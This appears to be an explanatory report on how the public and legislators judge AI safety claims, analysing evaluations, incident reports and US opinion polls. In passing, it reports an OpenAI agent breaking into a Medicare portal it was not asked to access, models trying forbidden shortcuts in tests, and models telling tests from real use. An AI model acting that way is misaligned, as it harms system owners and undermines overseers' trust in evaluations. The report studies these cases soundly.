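# How the public and legislators form beliefs about AI risk, and how to communicate technical safety claims to them

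## What is a technical safety claim, and who has to judge it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write software, answer expert-level questions and, when their makers connect them to other programs, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Government institutes, independent researchers and the companies that build these systems test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Much of what they publish consists of technical safety claims, which are statements about what an AI system can do, what it tends to do or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. These claims rest on tests or analysis that most of their audience cannot check.

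OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement from the company behind ChatGPT about a model it was preparing to release, makes claims about what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work. Astra could find unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and chain them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. To learn what the model tends to do, OpenAI gave it extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks in which a forbidden shortcut was available. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the shortcut in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. In a test of safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving banned help with hacking, compared with 59% for the older model. Newspaper readers and members of parliament cannot rerun any of these tests.

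### The forms such claims take

Many claims report the result of an evaluation, a structured test of an AI system's abilities or behaviour under stated conditions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is one example. AISI built a simulated company network and had Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, attack it. A full takeover required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. The model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts.

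Developers also announce whether a model has reached a danger threshold that they set themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards in place during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and on 1 September it said it believed Astra was. The August statement is easy to mistake for the September one, but it would have been true even if Astra had later turned out to fall short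 of the Critical level.

An expert's probability of catastrophe is a looser kind of claim, because no test produces it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. Researchers call this an existential risk, a term that also covers humanity permanently losing control over its future because of AI. Hinton's figure is a judgment based on his whole understanding of the field, so another expert can disagree with it but cannot replicate it.

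An incident report makes claims about something that has already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, on 10 September. The company wrote that its review "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". This is a weaker claim than saying the model accessed none, and its value depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched and what its logs contained.

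Services Australia's cybersecurity staff could check part of this, and five days after OpenAI's email they confirmed that the portal had a security flaw. People with less access to the system had to take more on trust. On 6 October, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The committee therefore relied on the company it was questioning for many of its facts. At the time, the government was considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents.

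Other proposals would require legislators to judge much more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laws that require risk assessments and independent testing, and let regulators block a release, or even training inside a company, when they find the risk unacceptable. A legislator who votes on such a law decides in advance which tests count and who runs them.

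### What people may mean by "AI risk"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

Malicious use, or misuse, is the use of AI to do harm, such as fraud, hacking or work on weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) covers a suspected case. Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

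Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases, in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time could not yet cause such a case. The Medicare breach meets only the first part of the definition. The agent did something nobody had asked it to do, but Information Age does not report that OpenAI tried and failed to shut it down.

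Systemic risks are the social harms that may follow when many people and firms use AI, and job loss is the most familiar. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with some of the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. When they wrote their review, studies from Denmark and the United States had found no effect on total employment, but several others had found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also count damage to people's judgement as a systemic risk, for instance when people accept an AI system's answers without scrutiny.

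One finding can be relevant to several of these harms. Astra's skill at hacking concerned OpenAI because criminals might use the model to attack a target and because the model might attack one without being told to. The company describes different safeguards for each risk. Someone who hears that a company has built a "dangerous model" and thinks of mass unemployment has misunderstood the claim, no matter how worried it makes them.

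### Belief, attitude, salience and policy preference

Worry is a poor guide to what a person has understood. It helps to distinguish people's beliefs, which can be true or false, from their attitudes, which are how good or bad they think AI is. Both differ from salience, which is how important the issue is to them compared with other issues, and from policy preferences, which are what they want the government to do about it.

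A nurse in Perth might assume that AI systems do only what their users ask. The Medicare story would change that belief by showing her that an agent on a research errand can break into a website that nobody told it to attack. She may still like AI on balance because it saves her an hour of paperwork a day, and rent and hospital staffing may still decide her vote. If she already thought that companies should have to report security breaches, her policy preference would not change. AI could also become a bigger concern for her after weeks of headlines, even if she learned nothing more about what the agent did.

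A survey question usually measures only one of these. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) cites an August poll by JWS Research in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. These figures show attitudes, but not which harm the 44% had in mind, whether any of them would change their vote over it, or whether their beliefs about AI are true.

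### Polls, before-and-after surveys and survey experiments

The JWS survey is a poll. The firm questioned a sample of people at one time to estimate how common each answer is in the population. In a random sample of 1,000 people, sampling error alone gives a figure like 44% a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. A poll can describe opinion quite precisely, but it does not identify what produced that opinion.

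Suppose the firm had asked again in October, after Australia's prime minister had made the breaches public, and 52% had chosen "risk". The breaches might not account for all of the extra 8 points, because in the same weeks OpenAI declared Astra a critical cybersecurity danger and Anthropic disclosed the suspected weapons research. Researchers cannot separate these causes with a before-and-after survey unless it has a control group (a comparable set of people whom the event did not reach). Interviewing the same people both times removes chance differences between two samples but does not rule out the other causes, and the first interview may itself lead people to follow the topic more closely.

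In a survey experiment, the researcher creates the control group by randomly assigning respondents to read different texts or answer differently worded questions. Half might read an account of the Medicare breach and half an unrelated article before everyone answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in age, politics, earlier worries and exposure to the news, apart from random differences that shrink as the groups grow. The researcher can therefore attribute differences in their answers to what she gave them, and she estimates the effect as the difference between the group averages. If 52% of those who read about the breach choose "risk" and 44% of the others do, the account raised the share by an estimated 8 points. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, so the true effect could plausibly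 be between 2 and 14 points.

This design sacrifices realism. Respondents read a text that many of them would have skipped at home, and they often answer minutes later, before anyone has contradicted it. The result also applies only to that text and that comparison. An account of the breach may seem to have a large effect when compared with an article on gardening, but a small one when compared with a different story about AI. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers have to interview people again some weeks later.

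### What counts as an accurate belief

An experimenter can measure whether a message made people more worried, but she needs something to compare their beliefs with to measure whether they became more accurate. On the largest questions, experts cannot provide that comparison. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible because they expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Others think even human extinction is plausible. The experts disagree mostly about the future: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against their operators, and how much access people will give them.

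A citizen who adopts Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% therefore agrees with one expert and disagrees with others. Averaging the experts' estimates does not help much. If half of a group of experts said 1% and the other half said 20%, the average would be 10.5%, which none of them believes, and it would hide the split. Surveys of experts, discussed in a later section, can show how wide such a split is, but not who is right.

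Despite this disagreement, we can judge accuracy by whether the audience understands what the testers or analysts found, under what conditions they found it, how certain the finding is and who disputes it. This report uses that working standard throughout.

The finding for Mythos Preview is that it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The conditions were that AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it was inside them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since a model with a true rate as low as 7% or as high as 65% could plausibly succeed three times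 in ten.

The date of a result matters as well. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic had announced the model, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. By June, the original result was still accurate for the version tested, but it no longer reflected the state of the technology.

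Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. They also note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If Astra could tell that the forbidden shortcuts were planted, its clean record in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. OpenAI cautioned that the figures describe test conditions, not normal use.

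Certainty is harder to convey when a developer expresses it in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a safety argument as numbered claims about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two careful readers could take "somewhat likely" to mean quite different odds, so even an accurate quotation may leave them with different beliefs.

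Disputes can be just as hard to see for an outsider who hears only that a model did not reach a threshold. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's decisions that its new model Mythos 5.2 had not reached certain thresholds. He accepted the decision on biological threats, though he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed the line. He rejected the decision on a threshold for how far AI speeds up the company's own research. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, so his objection holds only if the two are close in ability, as he believes they are.

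Few people will understand all of this about any claim, so researchers who use the standard have to treat accuracy as a matter of degree. The part about disputes can also be abused, because almost every finding has some critic, and a company or campaign that dislikes a result can publicize one. The audience therefore needs to know exactly what the critics reject and why. Someone can accept AISI's count of 3 in 10 and still doubt what it implies for a bank with a good security team. Two legislators who understand the count, the conditions and the doubts equally well may still vote differently on a testing law because one is willing to accept more risk.

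## How worried are people about AI, and how much depends on the question?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and more Americans expect harm from it than expect good. The measured level of worry depends on what pollsters ask. At the end of September 2026, one polling team reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, another found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Both results can be accurate, because people can be concerned about a risk without considering it high.

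### The rise in concern since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the longest run of comparable US figures. Pew, a nonpartisan institute, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 3,488 adults for the latest round, from 22 to 28 June 2026.

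| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned group grew by 14 points. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, so many people probably first encountered a capable chatbot in those months, but annual readings cannot establish the cause. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's 2021 question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and that its introduction gave speech and picture recognition as examples. Some respondents may have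 found that tamer than plain "AI", so the 2021 figure needs some care.

The national figure has barely moved since 2023, but only because concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults used to be the least worried group, but in 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Estimates for a single age group are less precise than the national one, so a change of 3 or 4 points in one year means little, but the shifts over three years are much larger.

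Beliefs about jobs also changed while the general feeling about AI stayed level. Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, found a steeper increase, with 70% expecting fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Someone who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2024 can become much surer that AI will destroy jobs without changing their answer to Pew's main question.

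### Three polls on human survival

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, three polling teams asked Americans about the possibility that AI ends humanity. The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey by the same university. The London firm Public First polled people online for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results. Ipsos polled a randomly recruited panel for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries the release.

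| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September; US adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35%, not so concerned 14%, not concerned at all 11% |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September; 2,064 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant risk 20%, moderate risk 26% |
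| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October; 2,545 US adults | How great a risk of human extinction the growth of AI brings | High risk 33% |

Most of the gap between 73% and 33% exists because the two figures count different answers. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who were "somewhat concerned", while Ipsos's 33% covers only those who chose "high risk". Counting only the "very concerned" lowers Quinnipiac's figure to 38%. In the Politico poll, 37% chose "significant risk" or "almost certain", the labels closest to Ipsos's "high risk". The share of people giving a strong answer therefore ranges from 33% to 38% across the three polls, and sampling error could explain much of the remaining difference.

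The wording probably matters too. People can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, as many parents are about a house fire. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, tell Public First that the risk is moderate, and not choose "high risk" for Ipsos. Someone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% still has to decide whether that is "high".

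Quinnipiac's question was also easier to agree with. AI systems "could potentially threaten" survival without ending it, and the phrase "future AI systems" has no time limit. Ipsos asked about extinction itself, alongside other dangers. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Respondents who rate several dangers together may reserve "high" for the ones they think most likely.

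These polls differ in wording, answer options, sample and date, so we cannot tell how many percentage points each difference accounts for. A survey experiment could separate these effects.

Readers who see only the headline number miss these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure counts everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. People who see a small risk also think AI could destroy humanity, so the share who think it possible may well be higher, while far fewer expect it to happen. Roser similarly treats Quinnipiac's 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is such a risk, but some of the "not so concerned" may also believe this without worrying much about it.

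### Which harms worry people most

Extinction ranked last among the five risks in the Ipsos release. The other four were hacking, job losses, people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62% saw a high risk of this), and greater economic inequality (54%).

Americans are also more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself. When the Quinnipiac University Poll made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, did not make them choose. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse. Quinnipiac's 33% therefore underestimates how many people fear AI agents, because many of the 52% fear them as well.

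Opinion also varies with the part of life a poll covers. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, a gap of 50 points. The gap was 15 points for the national economy and 5 for people's daily lives. Similarly, in the Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally (50% to 49%).

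### What the answer options do

In spring 2026, two polls that ran less than two weeks apart gave very different shares of "concerned" Americans. Quinnipiac University Poll asked people in March how concerned they were about AI, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, from a list that included "cautious", "skeptical" and "curious". Only 47% ticked "concerned". A mildly uneasy person has to choose a level of concern on Quinnipiac's scale, and "somewhat concerned" fits. YouGov's list also offered "cautious", which 54% ticked, so the same person could choose that word and leave "concerned" unticked.

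Removing the mild answer from a scale also changes the result. Fox News surveyed 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026 and found that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 47% were not very or not at all concerned. The poll had no "somewhat concerned" option. More than a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose that answer on human survival, and people like them would have had to overstate or understate their worry on Fox's scale. This is partly why the public looks evenly divided in the Fox poll.

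Many people choose a neutral answer when pollsters offer one. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). 40% expected a negative effect, 16% expected a positive one, 31% chose "equally positive and negative", and 13% were not sure. Many people who choose the neutral answer may have a considered view, since a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that US adults see both risks and benefits in AI.

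The sharpest contrast is between two Ipsos polls taken a few weeks apart. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports the first, Ipsos's poll for Reuters. In the four days to 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought the impact was positive, and the other half were not sure or did not answer. In the October poll for ABC and the *Post*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving only about 1% without an answer. The questions were not identical, but half the country is unlikely to have made up its mind in three weeks. People who would have answered "not sure" in September probably had to pick a side in October.

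Whether a survey offers a middle answer affects how we read the common finding that few Americans are positive about AI. Roser compares five surveys and concludes that the negative outnumber the positive in every one. He notes that the ratio is more than five to one in Pew's June survey, where 37% took the middle answer. In the October Ipsos poll, which had no middle answer, the ratio was about four to three. The negative outnumber the positive in both, as he concludes. But many people who would take a middle answer appear to choose "good" when there isn't one, so the small number of positive answers in Pew's survey does not mean that everyone else leans against AI.

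#### Opinions made up on the spot

Some survey respondents form an answer only when the interviewer asks the question. People who have never thought about a topic seldom say so. They base their answer on whatever comes to mind, such as a recent headline, a film or their general feeling about technology companies, and they might answer differently a week later.

Many people hold views on AI while claiming to know little about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 19% of adults felt they knew hardly anything about AI. Of these, 70% were still very or somewhat concerned about it, and only 4% gave no answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found a similar gap. About half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term impact with some frequency, yet a majority were concerned about it.

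A worry that people form quickly can still be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about a chemical plant may sensibly worry when one opens next door. People who feel well informed about AI worry too. Half of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But when respondents had no opinion before the call, a small change in wording can change their answers a lot.

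#### Acquiescence

Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer puts to them, out of politeness or to get through the survey faster. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it inflates support for whatever the statement asserts.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll question from May 2023 has this weakness. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* reports that 61% of more than 4,400 adults agreed that AI posed risks to humanity, while 22% disagreed. Suppose 15 of every 100 respondents would agree with any statement, and the other 85 answer according to their views. If 46 of those 85 think AI threatens humanity, 61 of the 100 will agree, although only 54% of those who answer according to their views see a threat.

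A pollster can detect the problem by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that AI poses no threat to humanity. In this example, the 39 people who believe it would agree, and so would the 15 who agree with everything, making 54. Agreement with the two statements would then add up to 115% (61% plus 54%), with the extra 15 points coming from the people who agree with both.

Something similar may happen when pollsters ask whether each of several events is "likely". Android Central (2025) covered an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. The headline was that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. If a majority did call that likely, more than one in ten respondents must have called both outcomes likely. Both could happen, since people could destroy themselves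 with an AI less intelligent than they are, but it would be surprising if so many respondents had that scenario in mind.

#### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Answers about what to do with AI also depend on the question, so the choice of figure can change how radical the public seems. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, and 55% said good and 13% bad. Campaigners could cite 48% or 30% as support for a halt, depending on which side they were on. Many people who might otherwise back a pause seem to prefer a slowdown when a poll offers that option.

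### Did the news of 2026 change opinion?

In summer and early autumn 2026, Americans heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and that AI researchers feared for humanity's survival. In the September poll that The Straits Times describes, 69% had followed reports that large AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If these stories had turned the public against AI, answers to questions that pollsters asked both before and after them should have become more negative.

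Quinnipiac asked twice in 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. If the September survey's margin of error was about the same as March's 3.3 points, the margin on the change is nearly 5 points. The true change in the share expecting more harm is then between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, so a large rise is very unlikely.

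The big change in this series came earlier, when the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of the increase came from people who had previously offered no opinion. Gallup (2026) also found that opinion had turned before the summer. By May 2026, after two years of improvement, attitudes towards AI had worsened among Americans, especially young adults.

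Reuters/Ipsos polled people periodically from March 2026 about AI's impact on society. The share who thought the impact was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest level so far. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. The result is consistent with the news having a modest effect or none.

A third comparison does not work well because only one of the two polls let people say they were unsure. In February, Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64%, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, and if we leave them out, the share falls from 75% in February to about 65% of those who answered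 in October. The most likely explanation is that unsure people mostly choose "about right" or "too slow" when a pollster does not let them say they are unsure. The comparison could hide a real change of several points in either direction.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey run for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, did report a change. Concern about particular dangers can rise while broad judgements of AI stay the same. Someone who already expects AI to make her working day worse may start to fear rogue agents as well, and Quinnipiac's question about daily life would not detect that. The fall from 80% "concerned" in Quinnipiac's March poll to 73% in September doesn't show that people became less worried, because the first figure is about AI in general and the second is about human survival.

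When most people already choose a worried answer, the scale also leaves little room for an increase. Fear of AI as a threat to humanity was already common in the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, before the events of 2026. On a different question, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that 73% were worried about increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68% in 2023.

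The evidence therefore rules out a sharp turn against AI in general, at least up to early autumn. General worry may have risen slightly, and fear of catastrophe may have risen more. To measure a change in that fear, a pollster would need to ask about human survival in the same words before and after the summer. The most recent of the five surveys that Roser compared in mid-November ended on 13 October, before the midterm election of 3 November.

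### How much AI matters to people

Few voters treat AI as a leading issue, even when they think it is likely to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of the full sample placed AI among their top two issues.

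About 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. Another quarter thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, hardly more than the share among voters as a whole.

The rest may still care about AI. With only two places on the list, a voter who is behind on her rent and has a sick child may leave out a danger she thinks is decades away. She may also think her vote cannot affect it. Or she may have called extinction "likely" without having thought about it before, and never strongly believed it. The poll results don't show which explanation is right, and because the poll came before the summer's news, they don't show whether AI has since become a higher priority.

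Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears seems to give a different result. Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("AI entered the ten greatest fears for the first time", 2026), a Greek news article, reports that 51.9% of 1,221 adults surveyed in April 2026 were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. This fear ranked third. Government corruption ranked first at 61.1%, and fear of damage to the economy ranked seventh at 49.7%.

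But Chapman first asked specifically about AI in 2026, so AI could not have made the list earlier, and its appearance there is not evidence that worry has risen. The ranks are also uncertain, because third and seventh place are 2.2 points apart and the survey's margin of error is 3.8 points.

Chapman's researchers let people report as many fears as they liked, while *The Argument* made them choose two. When people have to choose, many pick older dangers instead of AI. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% named nuclear war and 34% climate change. In an earlier poll, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults to rate their concern about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

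### Other countries

Politico and Public First polled adults in six countries in September 2026. According to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian news channel Digi24, more than half of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The share was nearly two-thirds in the United States, Canada, Britain and France, and lower in Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with the United States in the middle at 48%. In the August poll by JWS Research, Australians were also far more likely to see AI as a risk than as an opportunity.

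The poll does not support Digi24's headline that panic about AI is spreading globally. It was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show change. It also covered only six countries, all wealthy Western democracies, so it is no guide to opinion in India, Nigeria or China.

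## What do non-experts think AI is?

Two people who tell a pollster that they worry about AI may be picturing different things. One may think of a search engine that gives wrong answers, the other of a robot from a film. Psychologists call this a mental model, a simplified idea of how something works that a person uses to explain and predict what it does. Mental models affect how people interpret technical safety claims. Someone who pictures AI as a calculator will struggle to understand how an OpenAI agent could break into the Medicare portal, because a calculator does nothing until somebody presses a key.

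### What people compare AI to

People often find it hard to describe their own mental model of AI, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked for metaphors instead in *From tools to thieves*. In each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ___" in their own words, then answered questions about how much they used and trusted AI. The researchers removed answers that a chatbot seemed to have written, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group similar metaphors, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types. The table shows twelve of these types.

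| AI is like | Share of answers | What participants had in mind | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | A calculator, an engine or a Swiss Army knife | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | Something that reasons and solves problems | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Google, but with the answer picked out | Less common |
| An assistant | 8% | Someone who takes on tasks and makes some mistakes | More common |
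| A robot | 8% | A machine that tries to think, or the Terminator | More common |
| A computer | 7% | Software that processes a lot of data | Less common |
| A genie | 4% | A magical being that can do good or harm | No clear change |
| A child | 4% | Someone who learns from the people around them | More common |
| A teacher | 3% | A professor or coach who has the answers | More common |
| A friend | 2% | Someone clever whom you can ask anything | More common |
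| An animal | 2% | A trained dog or a tame wolf | No clear change |
| A thief | 0.5% | Someone who steals artists' work and people's jobs | No clear change |

No single picture of AI dominates. About 31% of the answers were tools, search engines, computers or libraries (another 5%), all of which do nothing until someone uses them. Few participants described a system that acts on its own against people's wishes. The closest were the robots and the "lifeforms" (2%), such as plants that might grow beyond human control. But the researchers asked how AI works, not what could go wrong, so a person who fears AI might still have answered "a calculator". They also finished collecting answers about two years before the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026.

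The samples matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but people who earn money on a website may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

Over the period, participants increasingly described AI as if it were a person. Cheng and colleagues measured this using a language model, an AI system trained on text, to estimate whether "he" or "she" fitted each sentence better than "it". The teacher metaphor counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The researchers also scored how warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem by comparing its wording with lists of words. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. These scores can be wrong for single answers; for example, the software rated "It grinds my gears" as warm. The shift from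 "computer" and "search engine" towards "teacher" and "friend" is better evidence because it does not depend on the scores.

People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warmer or more competent trusted it more. Those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more than average, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust between participants. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%, leaving most of it unexplained. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who have had good experiences with AI may choose friendlier comparisons. People who see AI as more human-like don't always trust it more. Women and non-binary participants gave more human-like metaphors than men did, but trusted AI less.

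### Machines that seem like people

Other researchers have found similar views of AI among teenagers. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, one student compared generative AI to a friend who is always there, and another to a psychologist because it analyses what people tell it.

People attributed human qualities to non-human things, a habit called anthropomorphism, long before chatbots existed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people do this. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and a circle move around a screen and described pursuit, conflict and escape. One theory is that evolution favoured this habit because mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm. Conversation strengthens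 the impression of a mind because, until recently, only people could sustain a conversation. Even users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy.

Fiction adds details that people have never seen in real life. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the robots rebel against humanity. Fictional machines can often both govern themselves (autonomy) and feel (sentience). Real AI agents have some autonomy, but most experts doubt that they feel anything. In one survey that Freire and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024. Many lay people, however, believe that sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030 (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*).

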